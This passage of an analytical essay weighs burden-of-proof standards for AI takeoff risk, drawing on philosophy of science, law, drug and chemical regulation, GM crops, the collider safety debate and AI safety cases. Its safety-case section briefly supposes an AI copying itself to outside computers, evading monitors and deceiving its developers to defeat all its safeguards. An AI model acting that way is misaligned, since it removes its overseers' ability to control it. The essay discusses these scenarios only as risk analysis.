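The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence scientists should require before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Someone checking a drug for a lethal ingredient should demand more confidence than someone checking belt buckles for defects. Rudner wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that there would be no uncontrollable chain reaction before they took the Chicago pile past the critical level, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

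Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to a pet monkey but not to a child. If a scientist declares it safe or unsafe, the verdict may suit the vet or the doctor but not both. If the scientist tells them both the probability that it is safe, each can decide whether to use it.

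Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report that a hypothesis has a probability of 90% is to accept another hypothesis, that 90% is the right figure. Jeffrey denied that scientists had to accept that second hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) adds that scientists make risky judgments long before they report a result. "Inductive risk", a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas extends it to the choice of methods and the description of data. For example, pathologists twice re-examined the liver slides from a 1978 study of rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and the original and two later examinations all gave different numbers of tumours. In the last one, seven experts settled their disagreements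 by majority vote. Treating borderline growths as cancer could lead to needlessly strict regulation, and treating them as harmless could put the public at risk, but a regulator who sees only the final count can't undo those choices.

Takeoff researchers have to make similar choices. AI Impacts judged only 14 of its 39 largest jumps robust, so its base rate depends heavily on its threshold for robustness. It published both numbers, which lets readers with different thresholds choose between them. Researchers can't do this for every small decision, so Douglas is right that a reported probability is never completely free of such judgments.

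Forecasters still shouldn't adjust their estimates to suit the stakes. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a fast takeoff is 5% but reports 15% because missing one would be a disaster. A government that has set its threshold at 10% for the same reason will then prepare when it shouldn't, because it and the forecaster have both allowed for the disaster. Douglas also holds that values help people decide which errors to risk but are not evidence for a hypothesis. For takeoff forecasts, Jeffrey's advice seems best, since companies and governments will use the same forecast to make different decisions.

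### Legal burdens set by their consequences

In an article also called *Burden of Proof*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (2012) asked how strong evidence should have to be if the aim is to make society better off, and found surprisingly little justification for the usual standards. Lawyers often defend the criminal standard by citing the high stakes of a conviction, but high stakes also make it worse to acquit a guilty person. Multiplying the consequences of both errors by the same number doesn't change which one is worse. Similarly, if L and C both become a thousand times larger, the threshold for preparing stays the same. The enormous stakes in AI therefore affect the threshold only if they make one error much worse than the other.

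Kaplow compares legal decisions with medical ones. A sensible doctor deciding whether to operate considers how much the operation would help a sick patient and how much it would hurt a healthy one, not just whether the patient is more than 50% likely to have the disease.

The comparison with medicine fits some areas of law better than others. When courts punish past acts, the standard of proof also affects how people behave beforehand. A low standard deters harmful acts but also discourages some harmless ones. Licences and drug approvals mainly concern future conduct, so a regulator can weigh harms and benefits much as a doctor does. It might approve a drug that helps fewer than half of patients if the benefit is dramatic and the side effects are mild. Decisions about preparing for takeoff also concern future conduct.

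Kaplow writes that for such decisions "the default is immaterial." In his analysis, the same evidence justifies the same choice whether the rule is to permit something unless there is reason to forbid it or to forbid it unless there is reason to permit it, and the default only breaks ties. If that were true of takeoff, people could stop arguing about the burden of proof for action and work out the threshold instead.

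But his simple model takes the strength of the evidence as given. In practice somebody has to gather it, and people have more reason to do so if they will lose without it. The default also matters in far more cases than ties when the inputs are very uncertain. If the probability of a fast takeoff could be anywhere from 4% to 81%, as in the earlier example, it could be above or below a threshold of either 10% or 40%. A government would then have to choose a default, or a way of combining the estimates, before it could decide.

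### Preparing for the wrong speed

The harm of 5 in the example was arbitrary, but preparing for a fast takeoff could do real damage in a slow one. A government that expects takeoff to last weeks might put all advanced AI research into one secret project to react quickly. If takeoff then lasted years, the secrecy would have kept out researchers and regulators who could have found problems. Conversely, a plan to test each generation of AI and write laws as problems appear could work over several years but would be useless if takeoff lasted a month.

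A slow takeoff has dangers too. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for slow takeoff, but accepts that it would probably involve more developers and spread powerful AI more widely. A safe AI might then have to compete with unsafe ones that people were already using. In a fast takeoff, if the first very powerful AI were safe, it might only have to prevent anyone from building an unsafe one.

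The argument from unequal stakes usually assumes that little goes wrong in a slow takeoff. If a slow takeoff could also end in catastrophe, moving a safety team from one problem to the other could do harm that far exceeds the team's salaries. Measures that help at either speed avoid this trade-off. Suppose that preparation takes resources worth 1 unit and brings an expected benefit of 10 units if takeoff is fast and 2 if it is slow. Preparation is then worthwhile whatever the probability of a fast takeoff, so nobody has to settle the dispute over speed first.

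### Whether slowing down now makes takeoff faster

Slowing AI development is one way to prepare, but it could make a later takeoff faster. If developers stop training larger models while chipmakers keep producing chips, unused computing power builds up, which is called a compute overhang. When the pause ends, developers could use all of it at once, and AI could improve suddenly.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* explains why someone might want to develop AI sooner, a view it attributes to OpenAI. Time during takeoff may be more valuable than time before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems and governments can see what they are regulating. One commenter guessed that a pause gains six months now but loses three months later. On that guess, the pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than twice as much as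 a month now. Another commenter thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research. If both guesses are right, the pause gains six months and loses the equivalent of 30 months now.

A third commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. This commenter imagined two equally likely worlds:

| World | Survival if companies accelerate | Survival if they do not |
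|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, and AI is very hard to make safe | 0% | 1% |
| Overhangs matter, and safety is merely tricky | 50% | 5% |
| Average | 25% | 3% |

On these figures, companies should accelerate unless the first world is at least 98% likely. Everyone's life is at stake in that world, but holding back improves the chance of survival by only one percentage point, so the size of the loss adds little to the case for holding back. The result depends heavily on the guess that acceleration would raise survival from 5% to 50% in the second world. If it raised survival only to 6%, the threshold would fall to 50%.

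*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* supports the overhang argument's claim that a pause could make takeoff faster, but undermines its case for using up spare computing power now. In the model, takeoff starts when AI reaches a fixed level of ability, which developers can reach through more spending, better chips or better software. If they pause work on software, they reach that level mainly through spending and chips. Many easy software improvements then remain for AI researchers to find during takeoff, which makes it faster. Spending more on training now has the same effect, so rushing to use up spare computing power could also backfire.

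In the model, when developers used up the room for more spending three times as fast before takeoff, takeoff's peak speed rose from 24 to 52 factors of ten per year. These numbers are illustrative, and most of the increase comes from the assumption that a bigger computer for training an AI can afterwards run more copies of it to do research. Without that assumption, the speed rose only from 25.5 to 28. A commenter also objected that the model treats the room for more spending as fixed, when it grows as the world makes more chips.

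*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models both the benefit and the drawback of a pause. In its model, the world's computing power doubles every six months, with or without a pause, and the capacity for AI research doubles every year. After a two-year pause, research would restart with four times its earlier capacity. But each year of safety research in the model cuts the danger at every later level of ability by almost two-thirds, so only about 13% of the danger would remain after two years.

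These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates, but they show that an overhang alone doesn't make a pause a mistake. The model also includes a rival country that is six months behind and keeps racing. With that rival included, some rules that slow the leader late in takeoff reduce the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one.

### What preparation and delay are worth

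*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much society should pay to avoid extinction from AI. Even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates, the answer is at least 10% of all consumption every year. This supports preparing against unlikely disasters less strongly than it appears to, because the calculation compares a risky future with one in which a good outcome is certain. In effect, it assumes that the spending always works. If it worked one time in ten, the same sum would be much harder to justify. The estimate is also for extinction, not fast takeoff, and either could happen without the other.

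Delaying superintelligence can do harm that funding safety research does not. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

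Average life expectancy leaves out something that most people care about. Judged by that average alone, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people today so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years. The model also counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom notes that, in theory, concern for future generations could justify very long delays if the delays made extinction less likely.

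Even if only existing people count, a short delay may need to reduce the risk of extinction only slightly to be worthwhile. About 31 million people die every six months, or 0.4% of the world's population. If AI would otherwise have prevented all of those deaths, a six-month pause would have to cut the risk by 0.4 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% might easily believe a pause would do that, but someone who puts it at 0.1% could not, because the required cut is larger than the whole risk.

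In Bostrom's more detailed models, a short pause once AGI exists, when researchers can test the actual system, is often better than a long one beforehand. Long delays are generally best only if the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses at a moderate or slow rate. Bostrom warns that pausing too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, though he doesn't endorse any particular policy. Waiting until AGI exists assumes that there will be time to stop between AGI and something far more powerful. A fast takeoff might not allow that, so people who expect one have more reason to arrange the pause in advance.

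### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Under the threshold rule, preparing for almost anything is worthwhile if L is large enough. For example, if preparation costs 1 and always works, it is worth preparing for a loss of ten billion even if the chance of that loss is only one in a billion.

Philosophers illustrate the problem with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. The passer-by doesn't believe him, but the stranger can keep raising the offer until even a tiny chance of the reward seems worth more than the wallet. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it always ranks a tiny chance of a large enough prize above a modest benefit that is certain.

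The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that the possible reward from God makes belief worthwhile even if God probably doesn't exist. Jeffrey found the same pattern in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends the search for knowledge. If knowledge is worth 1,000 units, it can be rational to look for it even if the chance of finding any is only 0.001.

One reply is that the probabilities in the takeoff debate are not tiny. Christiano's estimate of one in three is far higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging, and people insure their homes against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year. But the rule multiplies p, the probability of a fast takeoff, by s, the chance that a given measure makes the difference. If a fast takeoff has a 10% chance and a new law has a one in a million chance of making the difference, the law has a one in ten million chance of averting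 the catastrophe. Many such efforts may still add up to a reasonable chance, as many votes do in an election, provided that they don't all fail for the same reason.

Another reply is to ignore every probability below some limit, such as one in a million. This would stop the mugger, but which risks get ignored depends on how people divide them up. A thousand separate dangers, each with a one in two million chance of causing a disaster, would all fall below the limit, although the chance that at least one of them does so is about one in 2,000.

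A better reply to the mugger is that larger promises are less credible. If each tenfold increase in the promised reward makes him at least ten times less likely to deliver it, he gains nothing by raising the offer. The same reasoning applies to estimates of L that include trillions of people in the distant future, but not to the number of people alive now, which nobody has inflated to win an argument. The larger the assumed future, the more has to go right for it to exist, so p × s should include the chance that it will.

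Enormous losses also matter less than they seem to when either choice could lead to them. Suppose a pause would lower the chance of extinction by two in a thousand because it gives researchers more time, but raise it by three in a thousand because it creates an overhang. The pause would then make extinction more likely overall, whether extinction meant the loss of eight billion lives or a trillion. People who favour the pause would have to show that it lowers the risk more than it raises it, and people who oppose it because of the overhang would have to show the opposite.

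Some people would rather avoid these small probabilities. They could instead use the minimax rule, which resembles some precautionary rules, and choose the course whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey thought such extreme caution was sometimes appropriate, but that nobody had explained how to recognise when. In this example the rule doesn't favour either course, because the worst outcome of both is extinction.

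## Who has had to prove what in other disputes over risk

Governments often have to decide about a danger before anyone knows how large it is. Many have appealed to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of proof of harm is not enough reason to go ahead with an activity or to leave a possible danger alone. These rules differ widely in where they place the burden of proof.

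The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) contains the mildest well-known version of the precautionary principle. It bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. It doesn't specify who has to prove what, and someone who wants a restriction still has to point to a serious threat and a measure that is worth its cost.

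A statement by 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went much further. Reproduced in the Science & Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), it calls for precautions against any threat of harm, serious or not, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It sets no standard of proof, so a proponent can't tell how much evidence of safety would be enough. The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) asks proponents to prove "harmlessness" and repeats the Rio wording without "cost-effective". Nobody could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because no number of tests can prove that something will never do harm.

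In February 2000, the European Commission accepted that lawmakers could put the burden of proof on producers, as they already did for drugs and pesticides, but not as a general rule. It also wanted precautions to be proportionate.

### Drug approval in the United States

In 1937 an untested medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required drug companies to give the Food and Drug Administration evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The default still favoured the companies because, as Clarke explains in *50 Years Ago*, they could start selling 60 days after filing an application if the agency did not object.

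In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in many other countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve it because the company had little clinical evidence and no adequate data on long-term toxicity. She did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, and she didn't have to show that it did. By late 1961 foreign health officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports 17 cases in the United States, where the company had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients without approval.

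In 1962, Congress passed a law that ended the automatic approval of new drugs when the FDA did not object. Companies already had to show that a drug was safe, and the law also required them to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled clinical studies that it worked.

The new standard also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved for safety alone since 1938. Expert panels reviewed about 3,400 of them and found only 12% effective for everything their makers claimed. By 1984 the FDA had concluded that about a third were ineffective. Companies had evidently sold many ineffective drugs when they did not have to prove effectiveness.

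But the older default still applies to these older drugs, which may stay on sale while their cases remain open, according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. The agency issued one final decision in May 2026, 64 years after the law, and several cases are still unresolved. A delay costs the maker of a new drug money but lets the maker of an old one keep earning it. The default during a delay therefore matters even when both drugs have to meet the same standard.

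The stricter rules had drawbacks too. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critical account of the agency, credits the economist Sam Peltzman with the first serious cost-benefit study of the 1962 law. Peltzman found in 1973 that far fewer new drugs had reached the market since the law passed, and concluded that patients had lost more from missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. The size of that loss depends on the number of good drugs that companies would have developed without the law, which nobody could observe. People who would have benefited from a drug that never arrived also usually don't know it, so they can't complain as victims of a bad drug can.

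### Chemicals in Europe

Before 2007, European law treated chemicals much as American law had treated old drugs. About 100,000 substances on the market by 1981 could stay there without new tests, while companies had to test newer ones. Officials who suspected an old chemical was harmful had to investigate it themselves, and they put only 141 on their priority lists.

The European Union reversed this with a law called REACH, under the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year has to register it and supply information about its hazards. Larger quantities require more information. By the 2018 deadline for registering the last of the existing chemicals, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

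The European Chemicals Agency checks that each registration file is complete but examines only some in detail, and it has found many that lacked important safety information. Registration therefore does not mean that a substance is safe. In common-law terms, REACH gives every company a burden of production. A company has the burden of persuasion only for certain very hazardous substances, such as some that cause cancer. To keep using one of these after a set date, it must show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. For most other chemicals, officials who want a restriction must show that the risk is unacceptable.

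American officials had a much heavier burden under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, but in 1991 a court threw out most of it. Although asbestos was widely known to be deadly, the agency lost, largely because it had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the danger. Congress removed that requirement in 2016. Even strong evidence of harm may not be enough if the regulator must also prove that no less burdensome remedy would work.

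### Genetically modified crops

In the European Union, a company that wants to sell a genetically modified (GM) food must show that it won't harm people, animals or the environment. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the evidence, and national governments then vote. In the United States, the FDA decided in 1992 to treat foods from GM crops much like other foods. Developers are responsible for the foods' safety and usually consult the agency, but they don't need its approval. But other American agencies regulate field trials and crops that produce their own pesticides.

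By 2014 almost 90% of the maize and 94% of the soybeans in the United States were GM. For years, European farmers have grown only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize. The burden of proof explains only part of this difference. The European Food Safety Authority has repeatedly found GM crops as safe as ordinary ones, but governments often could not agree to approve them. Since 2015 they have also been able to ban cultivation for reasons unrelated to safety, so a developer can meet its burden of proof and still have its crop blocked.

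Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter rule, but only for risks of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. The proponent of an action must then show with near-certainty that it is safe. For smaller or local harms, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

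Their main argument is about repeated risks. If each exposure has an independent probability p of causing ruin, the chance of ruin after n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the total chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and over 99% after 50,000. Each risk may look reasonable alone, but a society that keeps accepting them will eventually be ruined. Taleb and his co-authors also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. They consider past survival poor evidence of safety, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the gun is empty.

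On this basis they would restrict GM crops severely but allow nuclear power on a small scale. A reactor accident can do terrible damage, but mainly to one region. GM plants can breed with wild ones and spread, and almost everyone eats maize in some form. Traditional breeders changed crops gradually and locally, so a harmful variety would usually die out before it reached the whole food supply.

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that a particular risk is too high. Ruin becomes certain only if the risks keep coming and don't shrink fast enough. If the first exposure has a 1% chance of causing ruin and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total chance of ruin never reaches 2%. Treating ruin as infinitely bad also prevents any comparison between two courses of action that could both cause it, since both have an infinite expected loss.

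Supporters of GM crops mostly dispute the classification. Breeders have used radiation and chemicals for decades to cause random mutations, and European law exempts many of the resulting crops from its GM rules. Genetic engineers usually make fewer and better-understood changes. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were less safe to eat than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues had argued, correctly, that a lack of observed harm cannot rule out hidden dangers, but this is also true of mutation breeding, so it can't justify treating GM crops differently. They also never describe how a GM crop would destroy humanity, which makes their argument that GM crops could cause ruin weaker than their argument for treating ruin separately.

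A fast takeoff that ended in human extinction would count as ruin by their definition, but their rule doesn't determine whether AI development has a real chance of causing such a takeoff.

### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, a European physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider to collide particles at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some critics feared that the collisions would produce a tiny black hole that would slowly swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

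No outside regulator had to approve the experiment on these grounds. The collider would start by default, and CERN chose both the people who assessed its safety and the standard they used. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes how the argument changed. A 2003 report for CERN said that black holes would evaporate almost immediately through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. The next year William Unruh, a physicist whose work had supported that theory, co-wrote a paper that called the question open. He later said, however, that physics would have to be very strange for black holes not to evaporate.

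CERN commissioned another review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which relied more on cosmic rays, particles from space that have hit the Earth for billions of years. Ellis and colleagues calculated that these particles had already put the Earth through the equivalent of about 100,000 complete collider programmes. But any black holes made by cosmic rays would move fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while the collider could produce slow ones that stayed. The reviewers therefore also cited white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast black holes. If cosmic rays made dangerous ones, these stars would not have survived as long as they have.

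Four of the five reviewers worked in CERN's own theory division. CERN then had five outside scientists on its policy committee examine the review, and they endorsed it. Although the evidence had not changed, Johnson noticed that the wording grew more confident at each stage. It went from no "risk of any significance" in a technical paper behind the review to "no conceivable danger" in the review itself, and the committee then thought the review excluded "any possibility" of danger.

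Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider who went to court carried the burden of proof. A judge in Hawaii dismissed one case for lack of jurisdiction. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected another because the complainant could not give a "coherent account" of how the collider would cause a disaster, according to the Independent's *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*. A court in Münster later relied on CERN's 2003 and 2008 reports, as Live Science reported in *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. An opponent therefore had to overcome evidence that the collider's owner had commissioned.

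The collider has run for years without destroying anything. John Ellis, one of the reviewers, had told colleagues that starting it would be the best answer to the critics. Johnson objected that this would prove little, since some scenarios involved black holes that grew very slowly. One critic had calculated that the Earth might be destroyed after slightly more than five years, and that prediction has failed. But the technical paper gave a minimum of 300,000 years for one scenario. A few years of operation are almost no evidence against that scenario, so the case against it still depends on observations of stars.

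### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Experts sometimes calculate extremely small probabilities of disaster. Michelangelo Mangano, another of the reviewers, spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a figure at face value, because it assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

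P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term covers the case where the experts are right, and the second covers the case where they have made a serious mistake. Suppose the reported risk is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in 1,000, the second term is one in a million, and the overall risk is about 1,000 times the reported figure.

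Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. One study that Ord and his co-authors cite estimates that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A safety study for an earlier collider in New York put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong. Two researchers did find a flaw in it after the collider had been running for five years. The argument used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

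The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument fails. The table starts from a reported risk of one in a billion and, following Ord and colleagues, a world population of 6.5 billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Overall risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million | About 6,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 million | About 650 |
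| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion | About 13 |

Someone who loses confidence in a safety argument has to fall back on a prior, so the formula shifts the dispute over defaults to the choice of that prior. Most physicists would probably choose something like the last row, or a much smaller risk, because a flaw in one argument gives them no reason to expect a black hole that would destroy the planet. Ord and his co-authors replied that people who choose such a low figure should defend it. They also recommended using independent arguments, since a second can still hold if the first fails. The collider's reviewers had partly done this by combining Hawking radiation with evidence from stars.

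Forecasts of takeoff are less extreme, but the formula can still change them a great deal. Suppose an argument from the history of technology puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 0.1%. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and a fast takeoff would then be 10% likely, the overall probability is about 2%. The formula can also lower a forecast. Under the same assumptions, an argument that a fast takeoff is 99% likely would support a probability of only about 81%.

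### Whether strong precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing because there are risks on every side. Banning a new drug may protect some patients but leave others to die of the disease it treats. Rejecting nuclear power may mean burning more coal. A rule against any action that might do serious harm would forbid going ahead, regulating, and everything in between. Sunstein thought the principle seemed to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, as when they assume that natural things are safe.

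Sunstein's objection is a good one against a rule that applies to every possible harm. It is weaker against the Rio Declaration, which allows governments to consider costs, and Sunstein himself supported special precautions against some catastrophes. Taleb and colleagues replied that he had failed to separate local harm from global ruin. Their distinction allows people to take local risks, such as crossing the road, but it doesn't help when the precaution might also cause global ruin.

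The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a narrower defence in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). He accepted judging choices by their worst outcomes, as the minimax (or maximin) rule does, but only under conditions that he adapted from John Rawls:

- People lack reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees.
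- The other choices could have unacceptable outcomes.
- All the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The last condition excludes merely imagined disasters, and physicists would say these include planet-eating black holes. Fast takeoff only partly meets the conditions. Forecasters give probabilities, but these differ so much that a government might reasonably distrust them all. An AI that cures most diseases would be an enormous gain, so many people would reject the second condition. The rule also requires a cautious choice whose worst outcome is acceptable, and a pause might not qualify if it let a reckless rival take the lead.

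In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel argues that a precaution should be proportional to the threat. Part of proportionality is consistency, which means that the version of the precautionary principle that supports a precaution must not also forbid it. If more than one precaution passes, governments should prefer the less costly one.

Suppose a government forbids anything that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. This rule would forbid AI development, but it would also forbid a pause, because the overhang a pause might create could plausibly cause a catastrophe too. The government could instead act only on catastrophes with a probability of at least 5%. If it put the risk from continued development at 10% and the risk from a pause at 3%, the revised rule would favor a pause. If a shorter pause worked as well, the government should choose that.

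Steel's approach answers Sunstein's objection because it rejects any rule that forbids every option. The approach doesn't require exact probabilities, but someone still has to judge which dangers are credible enough to count. For takeoff, making that judgement means returning to much of the original dispute.

### How takeoff differs from these cases

| Case | Test to pass | Can people undo the harm? | Small trials | Who must answer |
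|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Clinical trials | They can stop sales, but not reverse every injury | Yes | The manufacturer |
| Chemicals | Tests for toxicity and other hazards | Often not, if the substance persists | Mostly in laboratories | The maker or importer |
| GM crops | Safety studies and field trials | Disputed | Yes, if the plants don't spread | The developer |
| Collider | Comparison with cosmic rays and stars | No | Partly, at lower energies | CERN |
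| Fast takeoff | None that everyone accepts | Probably not | Weaker AI systems, perhaps | Several competing companies |

Drug companies can meet a heavy burden of proof because there is an accepted test, a trial that compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not. AI developers can test whether a model can do AI research, but no accepted test shows how fast a later model would improve itself. They also can't cite a natural precedent, as physicists did when they argued that particle colliders were safe because cosmic rays had long caused similar collisions without harm. AI safety cases, in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough for a particular use, are one attempt to fill this gap. Without an accepted test, a rule that requires proof of safety could amount to a ban.

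People have to make decisions about risk even without large statistical trials. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had to warn of danger without such trials, using only their judgement of the available evidence. NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

The burden of proof can increase with the number of people at risk. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans unless the FDA stops it, but it needs the agency's approval to sell the drug. Small trials are useful for drugs because early volunteers take low doses under close observation. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga similarly proposed that CERN raise the collider's energy step by step.

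Developers could test each AI system before building a slightly stronger one. But these tests are informative only if the stronger system behaves much like the weaker one, which isn't true of a nuclear pile near its threshold. Testing in small steps should give useful warning if Christiano is right about gradual progress, but if Yudkowsky is right, the last successful test might come just before the disaster. A developer that relies on small steps to prove safety is therefore assuming part of what the two men dispute, and has to support that assumption separately.

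Deciding who should carry the burden of proof is also harder for AI. The FDA can refuse one company's drug without making another company's drug more dangerous. If a government stops one AI developer, a less careful competitor may take its place, and the speed of takeoff depends on what all developers do. REACH puts similar duties on many companies at once, but it covers only the European market, and an AI takeoff could begin anywhere.

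A company would ask a regulator for permission to train or sell a particular model, not to cause a fast takeoff. Under a rule like the one for drugs, a company that defended its plans by predicting a slow takeoff would have to supply evidence for that prediction. Under the arrangement CERN had, the company's critics would have to explain coherently how a fast takeoff could happen. They could probably do so, since Yudkowsky and others have described several possible routes, but that wouldn't show that any of them is likely.

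## Whether AI developers should have to show safety first

Some people think that anyone who wants to build much more powerful AI should first have to show that it is safe, whatever the likely speed of takeoff. On this view, a developer who can't tell whether takeoff would last a week or ten years has no right to find out by building it. By the end of 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies had accepted parts of this position, but they still disagreed about what developers should have to show and who should judge it.

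### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. More than 50,000 people have signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

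This makes prohibition the default and puts the whole burden of persuasion on those who want to build. The standard is vague, because nobody has specified how many scientists make a consensus. It is also demanding, because no superintelligence would exist to test and scientists would have to reach their consensus by studying weaker systems. The second condition depends on public support rather than evidence. A developer could convince every scientist and still have to stop because the public did not want superintelligence, much as European governments can refuse a crop that their own experts consider safe.

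### What a safety case has to establish

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain already have to write them. An AI developer might start with the claim that using a model inside the company won't cause a catastrophe, and divide that claim into smaller ones. One might be that the model can't copy itself onto outside computers, and another that monitors would catch it if it tried. Each of these needs its own evidence, such as test results.

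The word "acceptably" means that the developer has to show that the risk is low, not zero, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can prove a negative. How hard it is to show this depends on the structure of the argument. If a case needs five independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, there is a 77% chance that they all are. If it relies on three independent safeguards, any one of which would prevent a disaster, and each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in 8,000. But an AI trying to deceive its developers might defeat all three in the same way, and the real chance of failure would then be much higher.

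Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes how safety cases could control the speed of AI development. Before deploying a model, a company would have to argue convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

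Westover wants AI development to slow down a great deal but opposes requiring developers to show safety first. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let companies continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

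Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that auditors approve 90% of the safe ones. If they approve only 20% of the dangerous ones, an approved model has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If pressure leads them to approve 80% of the dangerous ones, the chance is 9%, barely below the 10% chance before the audit. Westover also points out that thieves could steal the recipe for a dangerous model even if the company had never deployed it.

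These are good objections to relying on safety cases alone, but weaker objections to requiring them, because critics can challenge an argument that a company has to write down. If the burden of proof really is on the company, it has to wait when its case is inconclusive, even if the reason is that no convincing method exists yet.

### What employees and executives proposed in 2026

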